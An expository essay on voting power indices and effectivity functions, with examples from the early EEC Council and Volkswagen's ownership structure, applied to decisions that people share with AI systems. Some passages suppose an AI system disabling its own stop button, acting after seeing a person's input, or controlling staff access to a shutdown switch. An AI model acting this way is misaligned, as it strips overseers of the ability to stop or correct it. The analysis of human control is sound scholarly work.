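# Voting power indices as measures of how much a coalition can force

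## From "can force" to "how much power"

Voting power is the ability of a member of a decision-making body to affect what that body decides. A voting power index gives each member a score for that ability, based on the body's decision rule. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have used such indices to study parliaments, shareholders' meetings, the US Electoral College, the UN Security Council and the councils of the European Union. The standard scores depend only on the rule, not on what the members want or whom they like to work with, so researchers call what they measure *a priori* power.

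A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to this kind of power. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, opens with a council that decides by simple majority and whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes. Any two members have a majority and no member has one alone, so the member with 15 percent is in the same position as the member with 48.

### A council of six

The best-known case of the mismatch is the Council of the European Economic Community (EEC), a forerunner of the European Union. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the EEC's founding treaty, the Treaty of Rome, in 1957, and ministers of the six governments made decisions in the Council. For votes by qualified majority, Article 148 of the treaty (in the text that WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes) gave four votes each to France, Germany and Italy, two each to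 Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. Where the treaty required a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, a measure needed 12 of the 17 votes. Voting theorists write this rule as [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], with the quota first and the weights after it.

Luxembourg had no voting power under that rule. Its one vote could change the result only if the other countries in favour held exactly 11 votes, one short of the 12 needed. The other five countries each had an even number of votes, so their votes could never add up to 11.

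*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (Mayer, 2018) points out that Luxembourg had some voting power in the Council from 1958 to 1972, although textbooks often conclude that it had none. For measures that did not require a Commission proposal, the treaty required 12 votes and the approval of at least four countries. France, Germany and Italy had 12 votes together but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could be the fourth. This was the only case in which its vote was decisive, but it makes the textbook claim false for those measures.

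Luxembourg's voting power also rose above zero when the Community grew. After Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined in 1973, the new version of Article 148 in EUR-Lex's *Treaty Establishing the European Economic Community* gave Luxembourg two votes and the four largest members ten each, with a threshold of 41. The four largest members together were then one vote short, and Luxembourg's votes could take them past the threshold.

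### Who can force what

In game theory, the six countries are *players*, and a *coalition* is any set of players, including a single player or all of them. The countries that vote yes on a measure form a coalition even if their ministers have never discussed it. Six players can form 64 coalitions, counting the empty set.

A *simple game* is a rule that labels every coalition winning or losing, where adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. By convention, the empty coalition loses and the coalition of everybody wins. A *winning coalition* can force the outcome, here the Council's adoption of a Commission proposal, whatever the others do. Fourteen of the 64 coalitions win. Eight consist of the three large countries with any selection of the small ones, and six consist of two large countries with Belgium and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. Only four winning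 coalitions need the vote of every member (France, Germany and Italy; or any two of them with Belgium and the Netherlands), and Luxembourg is in none of them.

A *blocking coalition* is one without which the others cannot force the outcome in question. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021), which applies the same mathematics to the parts of a machine, defines it as a coalition whose outsiders together form a losing coalition. Blocking in the Council takes six votes, because that leaves the other members with 11. France and Belgium can block together, and so can any two large countries. Every winning coalition can also block. Of the 64 coalitions, 14 can either pass or stop a proposal, 36 can only stop one, and 14 can do neither.

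A *veto player* is a player who belongs to every winning coalition. The Council had none when it voted on an unamended Commission proposal. Even without France, for example, Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands together had the 12 votes needed to pass it. But Article 149 let the Council amend a proposal only by unanimous vote, which made every country a veto player on amendments. In the same meeting, Luxembourg could therefore have no effect on whether a proposal passed in its original form, but could block any amendment by voting no. A player's power in this sense depends on the voting rule and the outcome being decided.

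The last two terms concern the difference that a player makes. A *swing* is a case in which a coalition loses without a given player and wins with that player. A *null player* is a player who never has a swing, which was Luxembourg's position on unamended Commission proposals. (Many authors write "dummy" for the same thing.)

Simple games deal with one outcome at a time, which a coalition either can or cannot force. Plenty of decisions have more than two possible results, and for these there is a more general description. An *effectivity function* is a list, for each coalition, of the sets of outcomes within which it can force the result to fall. Write W for the set of all outcomes, C for a coalition and X for some of the outcomes in W. Then

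X ∈ E(C)

means that the members of C have a joint action that keeps the outcome inside X whatever the players outside C do. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, asks first for a joint strategy of the coalition, and then that this strategy lead to an outcome in X "no matter what strategies the other players choose". The order of the two halves matters. One joint strategy has to work against everything the others might do; if C could only reach X by first seeing their move and then picking a reply, X is not on its list.

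The Council has two possible outcomes, adopted and rejected. France, Germany and Italy together can force either {adopted} or {rejected}. France and Belgium can force {rejected} but not {adopted}. Luxembourg alone can force only {adopted, rejected}, which rules out neither outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) considers a richer decision by the same Council, how many millions to spend on a border-protection scheme. Each country names a sum, and a sum wins if the countries naming it hold at least 12 votes. The three large countries can then force any sum they like. For every coalition with fewer than 12 votes, the entry lists only W itself as what the coalition can force. This is wrong, at least if "no decision" counts as an outcome. France and Germany hold eight votes, leaving nine for the rest. If both name zero, no other sum can reach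 12, so the Council either spends nothing or decides nothing. A list that omits this power to prevent spending will undercount the power of everyone whose strength lies in blocking.

Neither description includes what the players want. In *Power in Game Forms*, Miller (2007) removes all preferences from the model, then defines power as a capacity to bring outcomes about or to preclude them. This makes it possible to describe a rule without guessing at anybody's motives, but it also means that a joint action the players would never take counts for as much as one they take every week.

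### What an index adds

A simple game classifies each coalition only as winning or losing. Germany alone and Belgium alone are both losing coalitions, and neither can block a decision by itself. These facts don't reveal the difference in power that anyone negotiating in the Council would have recognized. A power index measures that difference by counting how often each player turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it.

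For any one country, the other five can vote yes or no in 32 different combinations. On a Commission proposal, Germany has a swing in ten of the 32, Belgium in six and Luxembourg in none. Germany has twice as many votes as Belgium but less than twice as many swings.

| Swings, out of 32 | Votes | Commission proposal | Other measures | Commission proposal, Benelux as a bloc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
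| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The last column is based on a suggestion by Mayer. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had a long record of common positions and, from 1960, an economic union of their own. If they first settled their view by majority among the three and then cast their five votes together as a *bloc*, the Council would in effect have four players. Luxembourg would decide the bloc's vote whenever its two partners disagreed, and the bloc's vote could decide the Council's. Luxembourg would go from no swings to six, the same as Belgium, although the treaty is unchanged. Whether the three really bound themselves in this way is a question for historians, but the score depends on who one takes the players to be, and the text of a voting rule may not settle that.

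An index turns such counts into a score, and the two familiar indices use different methods. The Banzhaf measure treats every combination of the other players' votes as equally likely. The Shapley–Shubik index counts how often a player turns a coalition from losing to winning across the possible orders in which players could join. Both give Luxembourg a score of zero on Commission proposals because it has no swings.

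### Two lines of work

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the idea of measuring voting power to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that each state's representatives would vote as a bloc, giving the large states more than their fair share of power. His method was crude, and his fear proved groundless because party and economic interest divided Congress more than state lines did.

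Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, gave the first scientific treatment of voting power in 1946, while considering votes in the newly founded United Nations. He measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everybody else votes at random. Hardly anyone noticed his work. Two American game theorists, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, started afresh in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). They worried that people who redesign a legislature usually cannot tell in advance how the change will shift power, and may build in an unintended bias. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented much of Penrose's approach in 1965, when US courts were demanding that every citizen's vote carry equal weight and some legislatures hoped to comply by weighting their members' votes. In 1971 the sociologist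 James Coleman arrived at closely related measures, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf's work, and separated a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it.

Felsenthal and Machover blame this series of reinventions for a lasting confusion between two meanings of power. Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman meant influence, the chance that one's vote changes what the body does. Shapley and Shubik's index came from a theory about dividing a fixed prize among the winners, in which power is an expected share of the prize. Coleman objected that most committees have no prize to divide. They decide whether to do something, and the consequences fall on winners and losers alike. Felsenthal and Machover strongly favor the influence reading. Other scholars are less insistent on one reading, and Napel compares the indices to different maps of the same country. But Coleman's objection is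 hard to dismiss for anyone who wants to know what a group can *enforce*, because the ability to stop a decision is not a share of a prize taken from the other members.

The indices are still used. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026) examines how different thresholds would affect the power of today's member states. At present 13.2 percent of all possible coalitions can pass a measure, compared with about 22 percent for Commission proposals in the Council of 1958. The study finds that changing the thresholds could raise today's figure to 20.8 percent without changing any country's Shapley–Shubik index by more than 3.5 percent of its value. To that extent, how easily a body can act is separate from how its members share power.

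The second line of work kept the yes-or-no question and widened it. In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982), Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg developed effectivity functions to describe the blocking power of coalitions in committees whose members can coordinate their votes. They wanted to know which distributions of power always leave at least one stable outcome, one that no coalition both can and wants to overturn. In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002), the logician Marc Pauly built a formal language, coalition logic, on the same idea. The formula [C]φ means that coalition C can make the statement φ true. Each joint move leads to a new state with its own game, so the language can also describe procedures with several steps.

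Index theory thus offers degrees of power, mostly for decisions with two outcomes, while effectivity functions cover any number of outcomes but give no degrees. In both, a player need not be human and can be a country, a shareholder, or an AI system whose approval some procedure requires. As such AI systems take part in decisions, the people's index score may look like a measure of how much control they have left.

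The old Council gives a reason to hesitate before treating a count of swings as a measure of how much power a player has. On a Commission proposal, Belgium and the Netherlands had six swings each, compared with Germany's ten. Yet whenever France, Germany and Italy agreed, the three small countries could neither pass nor stop a proposal, even together, because their five votes were one short of the number needed to block it. If people held the small countries' seats and AI systems held the large ones, two of the three people would still have respectable scores, but the three could not enforce any outcome against AI systems acting together. Can an index of this kind measure how much people can still enforce when some of the players are AI systems?

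## Writing down who can force what

The treaty specified which coalitions could win in the Council of 1958. Decisions that people share with AI systems seldom come with such a text. A company might let an AI agent prepare payments, have an employee approve the large ones, and run a second program that can freeze the account, without writing down which of them together can get a payment through. To count swings in such a case, an analyst first has to construct the simple game from a description of who can do what.

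### From actions to a simple game

Begin with a list of the players and, for each player, a list of available actions. Then write down the outcome that every combination of actions produces, taking one action from each player. Game theorists call the result a *game form*: it has the rules of a game but nobody's preferences. From it one computes E(C), the list of sets that C can force, for every coalition C. The last step is to choose one set of outcomes X as the target, for example "no payment leaves the account", and define

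v_X(C) = 1 if X ∈ E(C), and v_X(C) = 0 otherwise.

The winning coalitions of v_X are exactly the coalitions that can force X.

In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini (2013) give an example in which two people each choose a Bach concert or a Stravinsky concert, so they end up together at Bach, together at Stravinsky, or apart. Someone who picks Bach rules out ending up together at Stravinsky, but can't determine whether the other person comes to Bach. Following Otten, Borm and colleagues (1995) in *Decomposable Effectivity Functions*, we can write the effectivity function E as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each coalition and a column for each set of outcomes.

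| Coalition | Bach | Apart | Stravinsky | Bach or apart | Stravinsky or apart | Bach or Stravinsky | Any outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is one v_X, so choosing a target means choosing a column. The two people can force "Bach", an evening together at Bach, only by acting jointly, whereas either of them can force "Bach or apart" alone. Yet each person has one swing out of two in both columns. For "Bach", a person makes the difference when the other has already joined the coalition, and for "Bach or apart" when the other has not. So a person who can secure a result alone may have the same number of swings as a person who depends entirely on somebody else's agreement.

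The choice of target can also decide whether a player counts at all. Otten and colleagues describe *additive* effectivity functions, in which each player has some veto power and each outcome has some resistance to a veto, with both adding up to 1. A coalition can force X if its veto power exceeds the total resistance of the outcomes outside X. Suppose that three players have veto power 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that each of four outcomes has resistance 0.25. To rule out one outcome takes more than 0.25, which either of the larger players has alone and the smallest player lacks, so the smallest is a null player. To rule out two takes more than 0.5, and now the smallest player has a swing: the largest player can't do it alone, but the two together can. To rule out three takes more than 0.75. The two larger players have 0.8 between them, no other pair has enough, and the smallest is a null player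 again. For any fixed target this is an ordinary weighted voting rule, and a narrower target raises the quota. (Karos and Peters (2018), in *Effectivity and power*, define indices on the whole effectivity function, so that no single target has to stand for the rest.)

Adding a member never turns a winning coalition of v_X into a losing one. If C can force X, it has a joint action that brings about X whatever the outsiders do. A newcomer to C was one of those outsiders, so the same joint action still works whatever the newcomer does. This argument holds only if E was computed from actions, and a list of legal rights may not behave this way. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, gives the example of a taxi driver who may smoke when alone in the car but not when a passenger objects.

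The entries for the empty coalition and for the coalition of all players need checking in the chosen column before any counting. If X contains every outcome that the players' actions can produce, X happens without anyone's help and even the empty coalition wins. If no combination of actions leads into X, even all the players together lose. Neither case is a simple game by the usual convention. In both, no player can turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so there are no swings and every index is zero, although the Banzhaf share comes out as zero divided by zero and has to be set to zero by hand. So if X is "the machine stops" and the people in charge of the machine score zero, it may be about to stop anyway, it may be impossible to stop, or other players may have all the power.

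### Incompatible results and undecided ones

An effectivity function computed from a game form is *superadditive*:

if C and D have no members in common, X ∈ E(C) and Y ∈ E(D), then X ∩ Y ∈ E(C ∪ D).

This is because C and D can each carry out their joint action at the same time, and the outcome then lies in both X and Y. Some outcome has to occur, so X and Y must overlap. So if one group can force a payment through, no separate group can force it to stop.

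If C wins in the simple game v_X, the players outside C lose in the game whose target is "not X". Both groups can still win in v_X itself, as the concertgoers do with "Bach or apart". Otten and colleagues call a simple game *proper* if a coalition and the players outside it never both win, so v_X need not be proper.

They also go the other way and build an effectivity function from a simple game. A winning coalition gets every non-empty set of outcomes on its list, and a losing coalition gets only W, the set of all outcomes. If the simple game is proper, the effectivity function is superadditive. But the method gives losing coalitions no power, which is wrong for a body like the Council, where many losing coalitions could still block. The simple game for one target doesn't determine the games for the others.

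A game is *determined* if, whenever a coalition C cannot force X, the players outside C can force "not X". This property is a converse to superadditivity. Council votes on Commission proposals were determined, because a coalition short of 12 votes left the other countries at least six, which was enough to block. Games in which the players act without seeing each other's choices are often not determined.

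Suppose a person and an AI system each press a left or right button at the same moment, and a machine stops only if their choices match.

| | AI system presses left | AI system presses right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person presses left | stop | continue |
| Person presses right | continue | stop |

Neither the person nor the AI system can force a stop, because the other may press a different button, and neither can force the machine to continue, because the other may press the same one. Each therefore has only {stop, continue} on the list. When a player cannot force X, the other side has a reply to each of that player's actions that leads outside X. To force "not X", however, the other side needs a single reply that works against all those actions, and here no single button does.

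Only the person and the AI system together can force a stop, so the person is a veto player in v_stop. The person alone is also a blocking coalition, because the AI system can't force a stop without them. But the person can't prevent a stop. Their veto means only that the AI system can't guarantee one by itself. In a determined game, a player with a veto over an outcome can also prevent it. Voting rules for two outcomes are mostly determined, which I think is why the voting literature treats having a veto and being able to prevent an outcome as the same thing.

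What a player can force depends on timing as well as on the wiring. Peleg studies the same structure with two people who each put on a white or a blue shirt. If they dress at the same time, neither can force the colours to match. If the second person sees the first one's shirt before choosing, that person's action is a rule that gives a response to each colour, and the rule "wear the same colour" forces a match. With the buttons, a player who sees the other's choice before pressing can force either result.

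| Swings on "stop", out of 2 | Person | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both press at the same moment | 1 | 1 |
| AI system sees the person's button first | 0 | 2 |
| Person sees the AI system's button first | 2 | 0 |

Whoever lists the actions therefore has to know what each player can observe before acting. An AI system that reads a person's input a millisecond before committing its own belongs in the second row, even if the two appear to act at the same time.

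"Can force" is a severe standard. In the simultaneous game, a person who tosses a coin stops the machine half the time whatever the AI system does, and E gives no credit for that. Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, relax the yes-or-no judgment in a different way. They let a function f grade each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and define a coalition's effectivity as the best grade it can guarantee:

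E(C, f) = max over C's joint actions of the min over the others' joint actions of f(outcome).

If the only grades are 0 and 1, this is the original definition. The degrees here measure how good a result a coalition can secure, whereas an index measures how often a player makes a difference.

### Which lists a real procedure can produce

A constitution or a company's rules may state who can bring about what before specifying a procedure, but those powers may be impossible to grant all at once through any set of actions. Suppose a firm's rules let its safety officer force a shutdown and its operations manager force the system to keep running. Those powers fail superadditivity, so no procedure can grant both.

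Peleg proved that if all the players together can force any outcome and the empty coalition can force only W, the set of all outcomes, then an effectivity function comes from some game form exactly when it is superadditive and every coalition that can force X can also force every set containing X. Hervé Moulin had given a construction of such a game form in 1983. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues point out in *On effectivity functions of game forms* (2010) that in both Peleg's and Moulin's constructions, the number of actions per player can be doubly exponential in the size of the effectivity function, so the constructions are more useful for proving that a game form exists than for designing a committee's rules.

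Pauly stated a similar theorem for games where some outcomes may be out of reach. His conditions, which he called *playability*, are superadditivity, closure under larger sets, and three more: every coalition can force W, no coalition can force the empty set, and all the players together can force any X whose opposite is not already certain. Every game satisfies these conditions. Pauly also claimed that every effectivity function satisfying them comes from a game, but Goranko and colleagues found that this is false when there are infinitely many outcomes.

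Their counterexample has one player, and the outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force any infinite set of numbers, and the empty coalition can force any set that leaves out only finitely many. All of Pauly's conditions hold, but no outcome can occur. For example, the empty coalition can force the set of all numbers except 7, so 7 never occurs, whatever the player does, and the same is true of every other number.

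The gap in Pauly's proof is in a step that fixes the actions of C's members to guarantee X. When C is empty, there are no actions to fix. Goranko and colleagues repair the theorem by adding a condition they call *true playability*. It requires the empty coalition's list to contain a smallest set, which consists of the outcomes that can actually occur. Equivalently, whenever all the players together can force X, they can force some single outcome in X. True playability follows from Pauly's conditions when there are finitely many outcomes, so the error does not affect committees that choose from a finite list. Kroupa and Teheux later derived the corrected theorem from Peleg's.

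### What an action leaves open

The sets in E(C) are coalition C's *alpha powers*. A coalition that can force X can also force every set that contains X, so E(C) includes both the results of C's actions and the weaker guarantees that follow from them. An *actual power* is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible after the coalition has chosen a joint action.

*Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) illustrates the difference with two AI-driven robots at a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to robot b, which sends its own command, "open" or "close", at the same time. Delegation works in one version, but in the other it is broken and the gate closes whenever robot a delegates. Every coalition has the same alpha powers in both versions. Robot a can force the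 gate open or closed, and robot b can force nothing. Robot a's actual powers differ, because only working delegation leaves both outcomes possible.

Since v_X depends only on alpha powers, any index computed from it gives b a zero in both versions. If b is a person and a is an AI system, the person scores zero whether the system regularly lets them make real decisions or gives them a switch that does nothing. The zero is defensible as a measure of what people can *enforce*, because b decides only when a allows it, but it would poorly describe who makes the decisions from day to day.

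The same paper drops three assumptions of the standard theory. The first is that players always have some action available, which fails once a game is over. The second, *independence*, is that separate coalitions can always combine their available actions. It fails for two people in a room with one chair, because either can sit down but not both at once. The third is that a full combination of actions has only one possible outcome. Chen and colleagues characterize which families of sets can arise as alpha powers and which as actual powers in two-player games, for all eight ways of keeping or dropping these assumptions.

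Their two-player conditions for actual powers are not sufficient for three players, because they don't ensure that the powers of overlapping coalitions, such as {a, b} and {b, c}, all come from one consistent set of joint actions. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) solves the problem for any finite number of players in the four cases that do not assume independence. When independence holds, the natural extra condition is still too weak for actual powers.

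### Who is in the game

All of this takes the list of players as given, and for AI systems that list is often the hardest part. Suppose a committee decides by majority, and its three members, a person and two copies of one AI model, have one vote each. If we count them as three separate players, each has two swings out of four. But if the copies always vote alike, they are a bloc with two of the three votes, and the person is a null player.

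Treating copies that cannot vote differently as one player avoids a contradiction. If they are counted as two players, independence fails as it does with the single chair, because one copy can vote yes and the other can vote no, but not in the same vote. The first copy can then force adoption by voting yes, since the second will vote yes too, and the second can force rejection by voting no. Two separate players can therefore force incompatible results, which superadditivity was supposed to exclude. In practice, copies that receive different inputs or sample their answers at random will sometimes disagree, so the analyst must judge how much agreement makes them one player before counting anything.

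Chance raises a related difficulty. Goranko and colleagues show that one can always add a player, the "decider", who settles whatever the others' actions leave open, without changing the powers of any non-empty coalition of the original players. Adding this player does no harm to E, but it can make an index misleading. Suppose a stop button works unless a relay fails, and we add the relay as a player. The person and the relay can force a stop together but not alone, so the person has one swing out of two. The person's Banzhaf measure is then one half, even if the relay works 999 times in 1,000.

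Peleg's model includes only legal actions, so it excludes coups, and a man with a duty to support his family cannot fulfil that duty by stealing. This is reasonable for studying a constitution. But if an AI system can disable its own stop button, a model that includes only permitted actions may overstate people's power to stop it.

People outside the game can also control its players. Owners can instruct a director, for example, and an operator can replace a model. Karos and Peters (2015), in *Indirect control and power in mutual control structures*, include these controllers as players. A *mutual control structure* assigns to each coalition the set of players it controls. Equivalently, each player has a simple game whose winning coalitions are the ones that control that player.

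Karos and Peters's main example is Volkswagen at the end of 2012. The Porsche families held 90 percent of the votes in a holding company, Porsche SE. Porsche SE held 50.7 percent of Volkswagen, and Volkswagen owned all of the carmaker Porsche AG. Important decisions at Volkswagen needed 80 percent of the votes. They conclude that Porsche SE could control Volkswagen only together with Lower Saxony, which had 20 percent, and Qatar, which had 17 percent.

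To find indirect control, one starts with a coalition, adds the players it controls, checks whom the enlarged coalition controls, and repeats until nothing changes. For example, the coalition of the families, Qatar and Lower Saxony controls Porsche SE in the first round, because the families alone control it. Adding Porsche SE gives the coalition control of Volkswagen, and adding Volkswagen gives it control of Porsche AG.

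In a game confined to Volkswagen's shareholders, Porsche SE, Qatar and Lower Saxony each have a Shapley–Shubik index of one third. Karos and Peters's index for the whole structure adds up a player's Shapley–Shubik indices in all the players' games and subtracts 1 if somebody controls that player. The families score about 1.12, Qatar and Lower Saxony 0.53 each, Volkswagen −0.30, Porsche SE −0.88 and Porsche AG −1. Porsche SE's score is negative because the families control it, and an AI system that holds a vote but takes instructions from its operator is in much the same position.

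These scores also depend on who is counted as a player. Karos and Peters treat Volkswagen's small investors as powerless. But those investors held 9.9 percent, and if they had voted together, they could have reached 80.6 percent with Porsche SE and Lower Saxony, without Qatar.

There is no settled method for modelling indirect control. Bertini, Mercik and Stach (2016) compare five models, beginning with one by Gianfranco Gambarelli and Guillermo Owen that removes the firms and assigns all the power to investors. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, judge such methods by whether they identify who ultimately controls a decision and, separately, whether they capture the influence of intermediaries. Removing the intermediaries makes sense if they do exactly as their controllers wish. A right to dismiss or retrain an AI system gives weaker control,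 because the system may act before anyone uses the right. Modelling this requires a game that unfolds over time.

Control can also run in a circle. Karos and Peters give an example with three players, each of whom controls the next. With indirect control included, every player controls everybody, and their index gives all three a score of zero. But each player is now under the command of both others, and the structure doesn't determine what happens if their orders conflict. People and AI systems could form such a loop if, for example, the staff can switch a system off and the system manages the staff's access to the switch. Which side can force the outcome then depends on who acts first, so one has to check the list of actions.

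## Choosing an index: Banzhaf, Coleman and Shapley–Shubik

Once an analyst has settled who the players are and what they can do, there is more than one way to count their power. To compare the methods, suppose a company's payment system releases money only if a person, H, and at least one of two AI agents, A and B, approve. The agents can disagree with each other, and nobody can get around the rule. There are eight possible combinations of votes.

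| Yes votes | Result | Players who could have changed the result alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No payment | None |
| H | No payment | A, B |
| A | No payment | H |
| B | No payment | H |
| A, B | No payment | H |
| H, A | Payment | H, A |
| H, B | Payment | H, B |
| H, A, B | Payment | H |

Three coalitions win and five lose. H has three swings, on joining {A}, {B} or {A, B}. A has one swing, on joining {H}, because H and B together don't need A. B's only swing is also on joining {H}. (Each swing appears in two rows of the table, before and after the player joins, so H's name is there six times and each agent's twice.)

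### Four ways to divide the swings

Here s is a player's number of swings, n is the number of players, w is the number of winning coalitions and l is the number of losing ones. The Banzhaf and Coleman scores differ only in what they divide s by.

| Score | Formula | H | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banzhaf measure | s / 2^(n−1) | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf share | s / (all players' swings) | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
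| Power to prevent | s / w | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate | s / l | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a voter's vote decides the result when everyone else votes at random. If A and B each toss a fair coin, their votes can fall in four equally likely ways, and H's vote decides the result in three of them, so H's measure is 3/4. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, show how the measure separates influence from luck. H's vote agrees with the result in seven of the eight rows of the table, but even a null player's vote agrees half the time. Doubling H's rate of agreement and subtracting 1 corrects for this luck and again gives 3/4 (2 × 7/8 − 1).

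They also give the monetary value of controlling a vote. Imagine an outsider who gains £1 million if the payment goes through and loses £1 million if it doesn't. With random votes, the payment goes through three times in eight, so the outsider expects to lose £250,000. If the outsider controls H's vote and always votes yes, the outsider expects to gain £500,000. The difference is £750,000, which in millions of pounds is H's Banzhaf measure, 0.75. Control of A's vote is worth only £250,000. For a company worried about bribery and hacking, the Banzhaf measure is a rough guide to which player an attacker would pay most to control.

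In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) analysed two powers, which come from separate parts of the table of votes. The power to prevent is the share of rows with a successful payment in which the player could have stopped it. H could have done so in all three of these rows and A in one. The power to initiate is the share of rows with a failed payment in which the player could have reversed the result. H could have done so in three of these five rows and A in one. The powers to initiate match the Banzhaf shares here only because the example happens to have five swings and five losing coalitions. H's power to prevent is 1 because H has a veto. Herne and Nurmi (1993) note in *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power in the EC Council* that dividing swings by winning coalitions gives every veto player a 1.

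The Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two powers, which means that its reciprocal is the average of their reciprocals. To prove this, take a player with at least one swing. The reciprocals of the two powers are w/s and l/s, and their average is

(w + l) / 2s.

Every coalition either wins or loses, so w + l = 2^n, and the average of the two reciprocals is 2^n / (2s) = 2^(n−1) / s. The reciprocal of this average is the Banzhaf measure, s / 2^(n−1). For H, the reciprocals are 1 and 5/3, their average is 4/3, and the Banzhaf measure is 3/4. A null player scores zero on all three measures. A harmonic mean lies nearer to the smaller of two numbers, so a player who can stop almost everything but start almost nothing has a low Banzhaf measure.

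### Counting orderings instead

For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine that the players join a coalition one at a time. In every ordering, exactly one of them turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Voting theorists call that player *pivotal*. The middle column below gives the pivotal player for all six orderings. (The last column is for a variant discussed further on.)

| Order | Pivotal if all vote yes | Pivotal if all vote no |
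| --- | --- | --- |
| H, A, B | A | H |
| H, B, A | B | H |
| A, H, B | H | H |
| B, H, A | H | H |
| A, B, H | H | B |
| B, A, H | H | A |

H is pivotal in four of the six orderings and each agent in one, so the Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The general formula adds up a weight for every coalition S at which the player has a swing:

weight of S = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here |S| is the number of members of S, and n! (n factorial) is the number of ways to order n players. The members of S can come before the player in |S|! orders, and the others can come after in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so the weight is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before the player.

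The two main indices therefore average over the same swings with different weights. Under the Banzhaf measure, all coalitions are equally likely, so every swing has a weight of 1/4. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, all orderings are equally likely, so H's swing at {A, B} has a weight of 1/3, because both A, B, H and B, A, H lead to it, while H's swings at {A} and {B} have a weight of 1/6 each. Each agent's only swing is at {H} and also has a weight of 1/6. H therefore scores three times as much as an agent by the Banzhaf measure and four times as much by the Shapley–Shubik index. In larger bodies the weights differ more. With five players, the Shapley–Shubik weight is 1/5 for a swing at the empty coalition or at all four others, but only 1/30 for a swing at two others, while the Banzhaf weight is always 1/16.

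Napel notes that the two indices always rank the players of a weighted voting rule in the same order, but he gives a rare example of another kind of rule, due to the mathematician Philip Straffin, for which they don't. A version with people and AI systems could be a decision that needs the approval of two bodies. One has four people, any two of whom can approve. The other has four AI systems, one with two votes and three with one vote each, and needs three votes to approve. By the Banzhaf measure, a person (12/64) is more powerful than an AI system with one vote (11/64). By the Shapley–Shubik index, the AI system (about 0.105) is more powerful than the person (about 0.093). A designer who wanted each person to outrank each of the smaller AI systems would have to choose an index before knowing whether this rule was acceptable.

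### What the indices assume about votes

Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices are both probabilities of casting the deciding vote, under different assumptions about how likely each player is to vote yes. He returned to the subject in a later chapter, *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities*. In the payment system, H's vote decides the result unless both agents vote no, and A's vote decides it if H votes yes and B votes no.

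Suppose first that each player votes yes with its own unknown probability, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, each agent votes no half the time, so both vote no with probability 1/4, and H's vote decides the outcome with probability 3/4. A's vote decides it with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. These probabilities are the Banzhaf measures.

Suppose that all three players have the same unknown probability p of voting yes, perhaps because they judge payments by a common standard. For a given p, H's vote decides with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and A's with probability p(1 − p). Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, these probabilities are 2/3 and 1/6, which are the Shapley–Shubik indices. Averaging over p gives the Shapley–Shubik index in general, because the average of p^|S| × (1 − p)^(n−|S|−1) is the weight of S in the formula above. A shared p makes the votes correlated,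 so both agents vote no a third of the time instead of a quarter, and H's vote decides less often.

Leech points out in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* that the Shapley–Shubik index needs a stronger assumption than the Banzhaf measure. All players must draw their probabilities of voting yes from a common uniform distribution. For the Banzhaf measure, it is enough that votes are independent and each player votes yes half the time on average.

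Neither assumption suits a mixed group very well. If A and B run on the same model, they may share a p with each other but not with H. Suppose they do, and H votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. H's vote then decides the outcome with probability 2/3, which is H's Shapley–Shubik score. Each agent's vote decides it with probability 1/4, which is that agent's Banzhaf score.

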